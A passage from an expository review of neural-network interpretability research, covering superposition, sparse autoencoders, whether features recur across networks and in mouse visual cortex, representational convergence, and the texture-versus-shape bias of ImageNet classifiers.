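of a dimension, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. A feature at right angles to all others has a share of 1, and each feature in an opposite pair has a share of one half. The most important features get a full dimension, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. In this paper's model, which uses a squaring step instead of ReLU, sharing pays only for features with a kurtosis above 3. A feature that is active with probability $p$, and otherwise zero, has a kurtosis of $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$ once its average is subtracted. The threshold therefore corresponds to being active less than about 21% of the time. (A feature that is almost always active also passes.)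 Visual features such as dog heads are easily rare enough.

#### From the toy model to InceptionV1

The toy model shows that gradient descent can produce superposition, and under what conditions. Because its hidden layer has no ReLU, rotating $W$ leaves the loss unchanged, so the axes of $h$ aren't privileged. The model therefore explains why features share dimensions, but not why a particular neuron should combine cats with cars. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

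A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition either. In the 45-degree example, each neuron's total before the ReLU depends on both features, yet the two feature directions are at right angles and there are as many dimensions as features. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions, which must overlap but still allow each feature's value to be recovered. To show that InceptionV1 uses superposition in this sense, researchers would have to identify its feature directions, which nobody knows in advance. The circuit that adds a car feature to dog neurons suggests superposition, because an earlier neuron carries only the car feature, but it is only one circuit.

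### Mixing without a shortage

Neurons can also be polysemantic when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, each feature has small random weights to all the neurons. If training favours sparse activations, a feature's largest weight tends to grow while its others shrink, until one neuron carries the feature. If two features happen to start with their largest weights to the same neuron, they can end up sharing it.

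A rough calculation shows how common this would be. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features share their strongest neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of such pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the expected number of feature pairs that share a neuron at the start is about five, even though there are ten neurons per feature. Training will separate some of these pairs, because two features with the same sign on a neuron interfere. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference, as in the two-feature case, so there is little pressure to separate the features. The network would need about 5,000 neurons to bring the expected number of shared pairs at the start below one.

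The pressure toward sparse activations can come from a penalty on the activations or from random noise in them. In the main version of the experiment, each input contains only one feature, so two features can share a neuron without increasing the error. This makes the result easier to obtain. If the two features occurred together often enough, the error signal would probably separate them. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report from the same research group, presents this as a second origin of polysemanticity that can operate alongside superposition.

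How to build a network without mixed neurons depends on what causes the mixing. If the cause is a shortage of neurons, the mixing should disappear once there are enough for all the features. If the cause is chance, the number of neurons has to grow with the square of the number of features. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that wider toy networks had more neurons with a single feature, but that the share of such neurons peaked at one neuron per feature and then fell. The researchers suspect that the widest networks needed more training, so the result doesn't clearly support the chance explanation.

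In the same experiments, networks also became more polysemantic as features became more frequent. Superposition doesn't predict this, because frequent features share dimensions less in the model of Elhage and colleagues. When features are active most of the time, a network may store them at right angles but along axes that don't match its neurons. Each neuron could then respond to several features without any superposition.

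### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, the neurons are the wrong place to look for them, and researchers need a way to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this by applying the idea of sparse coding to activations. It approximates a layer's activations $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E),$$

where the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions and the $f_i$ say how active each one is. Sparse coding searches for the best coefficients for every input separately. An autoencoder computes them in one step with the trained weights $W_E$, which makes it practical for billions of activations. In its original form, training minimises the same two costs as sparse coding, the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty.

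Suppose one neuron responds to two curves, and each curve also activates other neurons. A dictionary with one direction per curve can describe either curve with a single coefficient, whereas a dictionary that copied the neurons would need several and incur a larger penalty. The penalty therefore favours giving each curve its own direction.

The method assumes that activations are sums of feature directions. Klindt and colleagues tested this on an image transformer with pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. Adding the activations for the two separate pictures gave something close to the activations for the combined one. This held over ten such sets of pictures, while adding the pixels gave no comparable match. Ten sets is a small sample, but a network with many nonlinear layers need not behave this way.

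#### Splitting the double-curve neuron

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, using ImageNet photographs. For block 3b, the dictionary had eight times as many directions as the block has neurons. Most positions in a photograph activate few neurons, so she sampled positions with large activations more often. She tested the missing curve detectors she found there on the same kind of drawn arcs that the OpenAI team had used for the neurons. Each detector responded to arcs near its own orientation.

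The block's "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different orientations, look like cases of superposition. One of these neurons contributed mainly to three directions in the dictionary. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder. She trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties, and as the penalty rose, the double-curve direction weakened and the two single-curve directions strengthened.

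This is good evidence that the two curves are separable in the activations. It is weaker evidence that the double-curve direction was an error, because the penalty is the researcher's choice and not a property of InceptionV1. A strong enough penalty might also break up a combination that later layers use as a unit. Researchers could settle this by changing the activations along each direction and measuring the effect on block 4a.

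Other neurons also split into separate features. A neuron that responds to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur. A second-layer neuron that the OpenAI team had been unable to classify split into detectors for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex stripe patterns. Gorton calls her work a very early report and gives these as examples, without a systematic count. She also didn't run the same analysis on a randomized InceptionV1, and untrained networks can also yield dictionaries that look orderly.

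The size of a dictionary is not evidence of how many features a network has. Gorton chose the factor of eight before training, and an autoencoder will use many of its directions whether or not the network has that many features.

### Dictionaries that disagree

If sparse autoencoders found the features that a network really uses, two of them trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the directions in one dictionary to those in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by direction both gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

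Two dictionaries of about 33,000 directions for the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 directions for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Shared features had better written explanations on average, but many unshared features also had good ones, so the unshared features aren't just noise. For example, one unshared direction responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its closest partner in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to something unrelated.

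Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree with each other less than smaller ones do. This contradicts the simplest version of an optimistic view, in which the network has a long but fixed list of features and each dictionary has room for only some of them. Larger dictionaries would then agree more, since each would cover more of the list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the network truly uses.

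The amount of disagreement depends on the method. The low figures come from autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input. Autoencoders with ReLU and the penalty on absolute values, the kind Gorton used, agreed considerably more. Earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries of this type. So her curve detectors might reappear from another random start, and their regular spacing around the circle makes that more likely, but she didn't report such a test.

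#### Why training can settle on the wrong directions

Dictionaries can agree with each other and still be wrong. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that an autoencoder can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the true features. When the dictionary has more directions than there are features, many settings of the weights reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them.

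Training can also stop at a mixed solution with a positive error. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the activations contain two features at right angles, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the autoencoder has two units. The first unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as their average, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The second never responds. The squared error is one half for each feature, or 1 in total. Changing only the encoder weights slightly, or only the directions, can't reduce this error, and the silent unit receives no gradient. This is called a spurious partial minimum. The total error would also be 1 if the first unit responded to just one feature, so as long as the second unit stays silent, the reconstruction error doesn't favor a unit that carries one feature over a unit that carries both.

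Training doesn't necessarily get stuck at a partial minimum, since gradient descent changes the encoder and the directions together. But reviving silent units partway through training lowered the final error of an autoencoder on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which suggests that training does get stuck in a similar way in practice.

Another problem arises when one concept includes another, as "dog" includes "border collie". Because a dictionary is trained to use few coefficients, it can represent a border collie with the "border collie" direction alone and leave the "dog" direction inactive. The "dog" direction then responds to every breed except border collies. Researchers call this feature absorption, and someone who tested the direction only on huskies and retrievers would not notice it.

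Tang and colleagues also built artificial activations from 1,000 known features in 768 dimensions to count how many each method recovered. The version that keeps the largest coefficients recovered 85% of them, with a cosine above 0.95. The ReLU version recovered none, even though it agrees better across random starts, and its best matches had an average cosine of about 0.2. A differently tuned penalty might have helped it. Fixing some directions to known features in advance raised recovery of the remaining features only modestly, from 85% to 88% for the better method.

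In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue from a toy model that when a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs activations accurately with few active features, fewer of its features may have a single meaning.

### What remains of claim B

Claim B was that single neurons or directions track properties people can name, and that the network uses them. The rotation test makes this claim more credible for neurons, because single neurons track such properties much more often than random directions do. Studying single neurons is therefore not arbitrary. The evidence about curve neurons from drawn arcs and from the weights still stands.

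A neuron like 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, so claims about single features have to refer to directions in activation space instead of to the neuron. This also affects how experiments are interpreted. If a researcher silences the neuron and the network gets worse at recognising cats, the result doesn't show that the network relied on a cat-face feature, since silencing the neuron also removed its responses to cat legs and car fronts. Some of the damage that Bau and colleagues measured when they removed neurons from a scene classifier may have come from such additional meanings. An experiment in which silencing a neuron does no harm is also hard to interpret, because other neurons may carry most of the same feature.

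Sparse autoencoders supply candidate directions, but they are trained to reconstruct activations, not to reproduce what the next layer does with them. Shi and colleagues distinguish three claims: that a feature can be read from the activations, that a method has recovered the direction that stores it, and that the network uses it. Gorton's missing curve detectors can be read from the activations, and there is some evidence that she recovered their directions, but she didn't change the activations along those directions to test whether later layers use them. If two dictionaries for the same layer passed such a test with different directions, claim B would hold for both, and there would still be no single list of the network's features.

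## Whether the same features form in other networks and in brains

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can find different features, so a feature may depend partly on the method used to find it. A feature found in only one network raises a similar doubt. A curve neuron, for example, could be an accident of that network's starting weights, or researchers could have seen it because they were looking for it. If the feature also appears in networks with different starting weights, architectures and training photographs, accident is a poor explanation. Finding it repeatedly is less help against researchers' expectations, since people who expect curves may see them in every network. To address this, researchers need to apply the same fixed test to all the networks, including untrained ones.

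Whether features recur also affects how researchers can study networks. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could carry from one model to the next. If features don't recur, researchers will have to study a few important models one at a time and start again whenever those models change. *Position* (2026), a call for more research on how networks change during training, notes that people who find a circuit in the language model GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists in the larger GPT-2 Medium, or in another GPT-2 Small trained from a different random start.

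### The evidence of 2020

The universality hypothesis holds that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks. *Zoom In* proposed it in 2020 as a deliberately speculative claim and called its own evidence anecdotal. The paper reported curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. It also reported that a few low-level features recurred in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs labelled by scene, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

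A high-low frequency detector responds to fine texture on one side of its window and a smooth or blurry area on the other. InceptionV1 has fifteen of them in block 3a, and together they cover all orientations. They are a better test of universality than curve detectors because nobody had expected them. They often fire where an object in focus meets a blurred background, such as around a hummingbird's head feathers. They also fire where the brushed metal of a music player meets its shiny screen, so they don't specifically detect the edges of objects. Later neurons do use them to detect such edges. Of the 20 neurons in block 3b most strongly connected to them, eight detect boundaries of some kind.

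*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also explains how the network builds them. Let $W_{ji}(\delta)$ be the weight from neuron $i$ in an earlier layer to detector $j$ at offset $\delta$. The researchers approximated all these weights with two components:

$$W_{ji}(\delta) \approx h_i\,H_j(\delta) + l_i\,L_j(\delta), \qquad h_i,\ l_i \ge 0.$$

The lists $h$ and $l$ are the same for every detector. One list picks out neurons that respond to fine texture, and the other picks out neurons that respond to coarse patterns. Only the grids $H_j$ and $L_j$ differ, so each detector combines the same two groups of neurons in a different spatial arrangement. Where one grid is positive, the other is negative.

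The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They recovered the same two components from the weights of AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a ResNetV2-50. InceptionV1 passes its activations through a small number of channels just before block 3a. This bottleneck alone might explain why its result is so tidy, but some of the other networks don't have one. In an AlexNet trained on scenes, the researchers found only candidate detectors, for three orientations.

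Neurons are unlikely to match in function, depth and wiring by coincidence. But Olah and colleagues searched for two features they already knew and reported where they found them, so their results don't show what share of InceptionV1's features would reappear elsewhere. They leave open whether these two are typical.

### Matching neurons between training runs

Finding out whether two networks form the same features requires comparing whole layers. Researchers usually show both networks the same images and look for neurons whose activations rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues object that a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies could correlate highly and still be different features. As an invented example, suppose fur appears in 12% of image patches and dogs appear in 10%, always with their fur showing. Two perfect detectors that output 1 or 0 would then have a correlation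 of 0.90.

Images that show fur but no dog, such as a picture of a fur coat, would distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector. The weights would also distinguish them, because a dog detector should take input from neurons that detect snouts and ears. A match between two features is therefore most convincing when their neighbouring features also match and the same pattern of weights connects them. High-low frequency detectors largely meet this standard, but most large comparisons rely on correlation instead.

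Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the AlexNet type on ImageNet, with different random starting weights and everything else the same. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. For neuron $i$ in one network and neuron $j$ in the same layer of another, the researchers computed

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i-\mu_i)(b_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

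where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the activations, $\mu$ their averages and $\sigma$ their standard deviations over ImageNet's validation photographs. They then gave each neuron the partner with which it correlated best.

In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations near 1, while the worst-matched had no partner with which they correlated above about 0.3. The other convolutional layers also had both well-matched and poorly matched neurons. On average, the matches were strongest in the first layer and weakest in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also picks up nonlinear relations, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

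Li and colleagues conclude that some features form reliably and others only in some runs. But when a neuron has no partner in another network, that network may still represent the same feature. When the researchers required each neuron to have its own partner, some matches became much worse. They suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces and another five, which leaves one neuron unpaired even though both networks represent the same range of faces. More generally, they found signs that groups of neurons in different networks cover the same small set of directions but divide it up differently.

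*Polymorphism Is Rotation* counts two training runs as having learned the same features if some rotation of one network's activations lines up its feature directions with the other's. This definition of universality seems too easy to satisfy, because a rotation can carry any set of perpendicular directions onto any other set of the same size, apart from a possible mirror reversal. The definition becomes demanding only if researchers fit the rotation on some inputs and then check that the activations agree on others.

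Language models show a similar mix of agreement and variation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and called a neuron universal if its activations correlated highly across them. Such neurons appeared early and became more common during training, especially in the deeper layers. Over 80% of them remained universal at later checkpoints. Silencing them significantly raised the loss, so the models evidently use them.

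Silencing is a useful additional test because a feature can persist in a trained network with little effect on its output. *Position* recounts a 2023 finding that class-selective neurons are a leftover from early training and a poor guide to how a good classifier works. It also cites research in which the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing a word's senses were in different layers in different runs. In *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), four runs of a small language model had very similar large-scale structure, but also differences whose source the researchers didn't trace.

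### One dictionary for several networks

If features are directions, matching single neurons will miss some of what networks share. A newer approach trains one sparse autoencoder on several networks at once. The networks share a single list of features, but each network has its own encoder and its own direction for every feature.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied this to the last layers of three image networks trained in different ways. ViT learned from ImageNet labels, SigLIP learned to match images with text, and DinoV2 learned from images without labels. The dictionary had 6,144 features. For every pair of networks, encoding one network's activations and decoding them into the other's was more accurate than guessing the average activation. The shared features included colours, dog faces, bolts and curves. Images built to activate the curve feature showed curves in all three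 networks, though DinoV2 responded more strongly to large curves.

More than 1,000 features fired equally often in the three networks. Equal frequency is weak evidence, because two networks can use a feature equally often on different images. The researchers therefore also measured, for feature $k$ and network $i$,

$$\frac{\text{patches on which feature } k \text{ fires in all three networks}}{\text{patches on which it fires in network } i}.$$

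This share was 27% for DinoV2, 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP. For roughly the 100 features that contributed most to the reconstruction, it was between 50% and 80%. The networks thus seem to share a core of important features, but many others only loosely or not at all. Some features fired only in DinoV2, including ones for lines converging on a vanishing point and for tilted views. DinoV2's training rewards consistent outputs for different crops of the same picture, which may be why it has features for viewpoint.

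Joint training rewards sharing, so it may itself produce some of the shared features. To check, the researchers compared the shared dictionary with autoencoders trained on each network separately. Only 38% of the shared features had a reasonably close counterpart (a cosine similarity above 0.5) in ViT's own dictionary, 26% in DinoV2's and 23% in SigLIP's. Random directions had none. Joint training didn't necessarily produce the rest, since separate dictionaries for one network also differ from each other.

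In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did the same for four language models of about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. The models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers divided it into stretches that lined up across all four. In half of the training steps, they used only one randomly chosen model to select the active features, so that the dictionary would later work with each model on its own.

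The shared dictionary explained an average of 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on each model separately. When the four models' activations jointly determined which features were active, Qwen3's values for those features reconstructed 73.8% of the variance in Llama's activations. When each model's activations determined its active features separately, the activations of a shared feature correlated across models 1.8 times as strongly as those of features matched between separate autoencoders. Written descriptions of the features also applied across models, although training did not directly reward this.

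Ognev and colleagues warn that training the shared dictionary may itself produce some of this agreement, and they claim only that these four models can share one. All four models also processed the same text, so they could easily share single-word features, like those Heap and colleagues found in untrained transformers, without having learned anything. Training a shared dictionary on randomised copies of the four models would show how much of the agreement depends on what the models learned.

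### A lottery among directions

Training runs can differ in which features form, or only in which neuron or direction represents each feature. Chance clearly affects where a feature ends up. In the example with four objects, the sign of one random starting weight determined whether the neuron came to detect curves or straight edges.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, offers a theory of the moment when such choices happen. It describes a network's activations with $K$ cluster centres that don't influence the network. All the centres start at the average activation. Each cluster has precision $\beta$, so a higher $\beta$ means tighter clusters. If someone nudges the centres apart along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the curvature of the loss is

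$$\lambda_i = \frac{\beta}{K}\,\big(1 - \beta\,\sigma_i^2\big).$$

While this is positive, the centres fall back together. It first turns negative along the direction of greatest variance, when $\beta$ passes $\beta_c = 1/\sigma_{\max}^2$. Just beyond that point, the separation $\varepsilon$ between centres follows

$$\frac{d\varepsilon}{dt} = (\beta - \beta_c)\,\varepsilon - \alpha\,\varepsilon^3 + \text{noise}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

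The first term makes a small separation grow, and the second limits that growth. Positive and negative $\varepsilon$ are equally good solutions, so small accidents determine the sign, and the growth then makes it hard to reverse. Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation.

Yang tested whether what a direction represents is set early in training, using a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 directions trained for 20,000 steps on one layer of a Pythia model. Yang measured each direction's purity, the share of the most common part of speech among the 100 tokens that activate it most. Before the bifurcation, at about step 261, a direction's purity barely predicted its final purity. By step 1,000, the rank correlation between the two was 0.41. The purest tenth of directions at that stage ended with an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the least pure tenth and 0.22 expected by chance.

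This lottery is among the autoencoder's directions. The Pythia model was already trained and didn't change, so the experiment can't show that chance decides which features a network forms. A correlation of 0.41 also leaves most of the final ranking undecided at step 1,000. Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee useful features. In networks learning modular addition, Yang found that $\beta$ passed $\beta_c$ within 60 steps in every run, but the networks trained without weight decay still failed on new sums after 50,000 steps.

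The lottery plausibly extends to ordinary networks, because Li and colleagues found some features in only some of their runs. Testing this would require training many copies of a network and checking whether a feature missing from one copy's neurons is also missing from its directions.

### High-low frequency detectors in mice

Monkeys have a counterpart to curve detectors, the curvature-selective V4 cells that Pospisil and colleagues compared with AlexNet. But physiologists knew about those cells before researchers found curve detectors in networks. Olah and colleagues proposed a harder test, finding an unfamiliar feature in a network and then looking for it in a brain. They wrote that a success would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

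*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports cells that resemble them. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. Overnight they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to generate the image predicted to excite a neuron most, and 20 others that differed from one another as much as possible but were still predicted to produce at least 85% of that response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Averaged over 500 neurons, the varied images produced 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the prediction.

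For many neurons, the 20 images shared a fixed pattern in one part of the neuron's window and had different pieces of one texture in the other. To test this, the researchers built new images with a fixed pattern on one side and random crops of a texture on the other. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, whereas images with texture across the whole window produced only 31%.

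In 77% of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then used the predictive network to test pictures in which stripes replaced both the object and the background. Nearly all the model neurons responded most to a picture containing a boundary. The stripes on either side of the preferred boundary differed only in fineness for 39%, only in orientation for 22%, and in both for 38%. Ding and colleagues note the similarity to high-low frequency detectors.

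So the suggestion of 2020 has been at least partly borne out. The researchers searched for whatever variation a neuron tolerates, without assuming that fineness would matter, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern because they wanted to. (They may well have known of the idea. Sophia Sanborn, whom the *Zoom In* team thanked for discussions of neuroscience, is one of the authors.)

The match isn't exact, because the coarse side of the detector in InceptionV1 draws on neurons that respond to coarse patterns in general, while a mouse neuron requires a particular pattern there. The method also divides every neuron's window in two, so the 77% describes a tendency, not the number of high-low frequency detectors. The study found the preference for boundaries in striped pictures by using the predictive network, not by recording from mice as they looked at the pictures. It also doesn't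 show that primates have such cells.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image and text networks, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see are shadows of a truer world.

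The evidence consists of similarity scores for whole layers. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two networks spread out the same $n$ inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two sets of activations, with one row per input and the averages removed, its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ adds up the squares of all entries. A more local score takes each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in one network and counts how many are also among its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other.

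Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can score higher on CKA without being more alike. If two networks with $d$ neurons each respond to $n$ inputs with independent random numbers, their CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs. The neighbour score for $k$ neighbours has a chance level of $k/(n-1)$ whatever the width, or about 1% for ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs. Depth can also inflate scores, because researchers usually report the highest score over all pairs of layers, and the highest of many chance scores rises with the number of pairs.

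To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network, so that its activations for a photograph were compared with the other network's activations for an unrelated caption. They recomputed the best score across layers for each of about 200 shuffles and counted only similarity above nearly all of the shuffled scores. They tested 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 pictures with text. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close together, but not on the distances between them, and they name this the Aristotelian hypothesis, after Plato's student.

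The dispute is unresolved. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can by itself remove the trend in CKA, so they consider convergence of the overall geometry an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, since neighbour lists, unlike CKA, ignore distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the representations converge to.

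The philosophical paper *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data. But it objects to inferring a single underlying reality from that convergence, because networks can also agree on a spurious correlation.

Even complete convergence in these scores would be weak evidence that networks share curve detectors. Rotating a layer doesn't change its CKA with another layer or its nearest neighbours, so two networks could score perfectly even if only one has neurons that people can interpret. Networks can also agree about neighbours without sharing features. For example, an image network and a language model may both place airplanes near helicopters for different reasons.

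### Data, architecture, task or world

Networks might form the same features because they share an architecture, a task or a kind of data, or because the world has a structure that any good predictor would learn. These explanations can all be partly true, and most comparisons between networks change several conditions at once, such as the architecture and the data.

Architecture is the easiest to examine, since an untrained network has the architecture and nothing else. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared data. This result undermines the idea that training always brings networks closer overall, but it doesn't rule out that trained networks share newly formed features. Untrained models may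 represent a few simple properties, such as the current word, in nearly the same way, while trained models may share many more features but differ in others. Architecture alone clearly doesn't explain curve features, because the strongest curve tuning in AlexNet appeared only with training and the shared curve feature also appeared in ViT, a transformer.

A shared task can't fully explain the curve feature either, because DinoV2 has it without learning from labels. Tasks seem to matter more for complex features, such as DinoV2's perspective lines or the dog and lamp detectors in classifiers. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares this to mammals, whose early visual areas have similar edge detectors across species, while the later stages, which guide behaviour, differ greatly.

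Data and world are the hardest to separate, because the world affects a network only through its data. For example, ImageNet and Places365 consist of photographs, and photographers tend to focus on a subject and let the background blur. High-low frequency detectors might reflect that habit. If so, they should be rare in networks trained on pictures in which everything is in focus. The detectors in mice are evidence against this explanation, since mouse visual cortex didn't develop by looking at photographs. But eyes also blur what they aren't focused on, and many objects have a finer texture than their surroundings even without blur.

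To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change one condition at a time, with several random starts for each. They could compare the same photographs with different labels, the same labels with a different architecture, and the same network with sharp or blurred backgrounds. Using existing measurements, they could then show every network the same drawn arcs and patterns of fine and coarse texture, include untrained networks for comparison, and count how many contain each kind of detector.

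## Where training produces shortcuts and scattered representations

Networks trained on similar photographs share some features, but not necessarily ones people would have chosen. Gradient descent strengthens whatever lowers the loss. If redness separates the training objects as well as curvature does, a neuron learns both, and real photographs contain many such coincidences. Researchers call a property a shortcut if it predicts the training labels but isn't what people think the task is about. Texture is the best-known candidate in image classifiers.

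### Cats with elephant skin

Two findings had already cast doubt on the usual view that image classifiers, like people, recognise objects mainly by shape. Networks could still classify pictures that kept an object's texture but had lost its overall shape, and they were bad at recognising sketches.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape or by texture. They used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the cat image, and none of its top three guesses was a kind of cat.

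For the full experiment, the researchers started from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, all of which four networks had classified correctly. They combined these into 1,280 hybrids. Participants saw a hybrid for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a bear, a bottle or a clock. The networks' 1,000 names were grouped into the same 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers matched the shape and $n_t$ matched the texture, the shape bias is

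$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, so the architecture with the ten curve neurons classified images by texture in more than two thirds of the cases counted.

The networks' reliance on texture seems to come largely from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which left the objects' shapes mostly intact but made their textures useless for identifying them. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels included the right name in its top five guesses 70% of the time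 when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time when trained and tested on the repainted version. Texture is therefore an easy and reliable clue on ordinary ImageNet, so training can strongly reinforce a neuron that detects it, even though nothing explicitly rewards detecting texture.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the hybrids favoured texture over shape. The texture pictures also contained colour and bits of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over both the object and the background, so texture covered more of the image. Participants clicked on silhouette icons, which may have biased them toward shape.

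Their own test removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid disrupted local shape too. A filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges reduced texture, and converting the photographs to grey removed colour. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the results. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

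| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

CLIP, which learned to match images with text, came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mostly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence.

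The comparison between texture and local shape is uneven. On a sample of photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the smoothing filter left texture at 52% of its original score, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left shape at 18%. A network that relies equally on both cues should therefore suffer more from the shuffle. The researchers also acknowledge that shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet.

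The fall to 27.6% is still hard to explain if the network uses only texture. Texture, as Geirhos and colleagues define it, has the same statistics throughout a region, so most of it survives shuffling. The pieces were about 37 pixels wide, larger than the 33-pixel patches from which Brendel and Bethge's network could name most ImageNet photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 therefore seems to use arrangements larger than the pieces, which the task doesn't strictly require, unless the false edges caused most of the fall.

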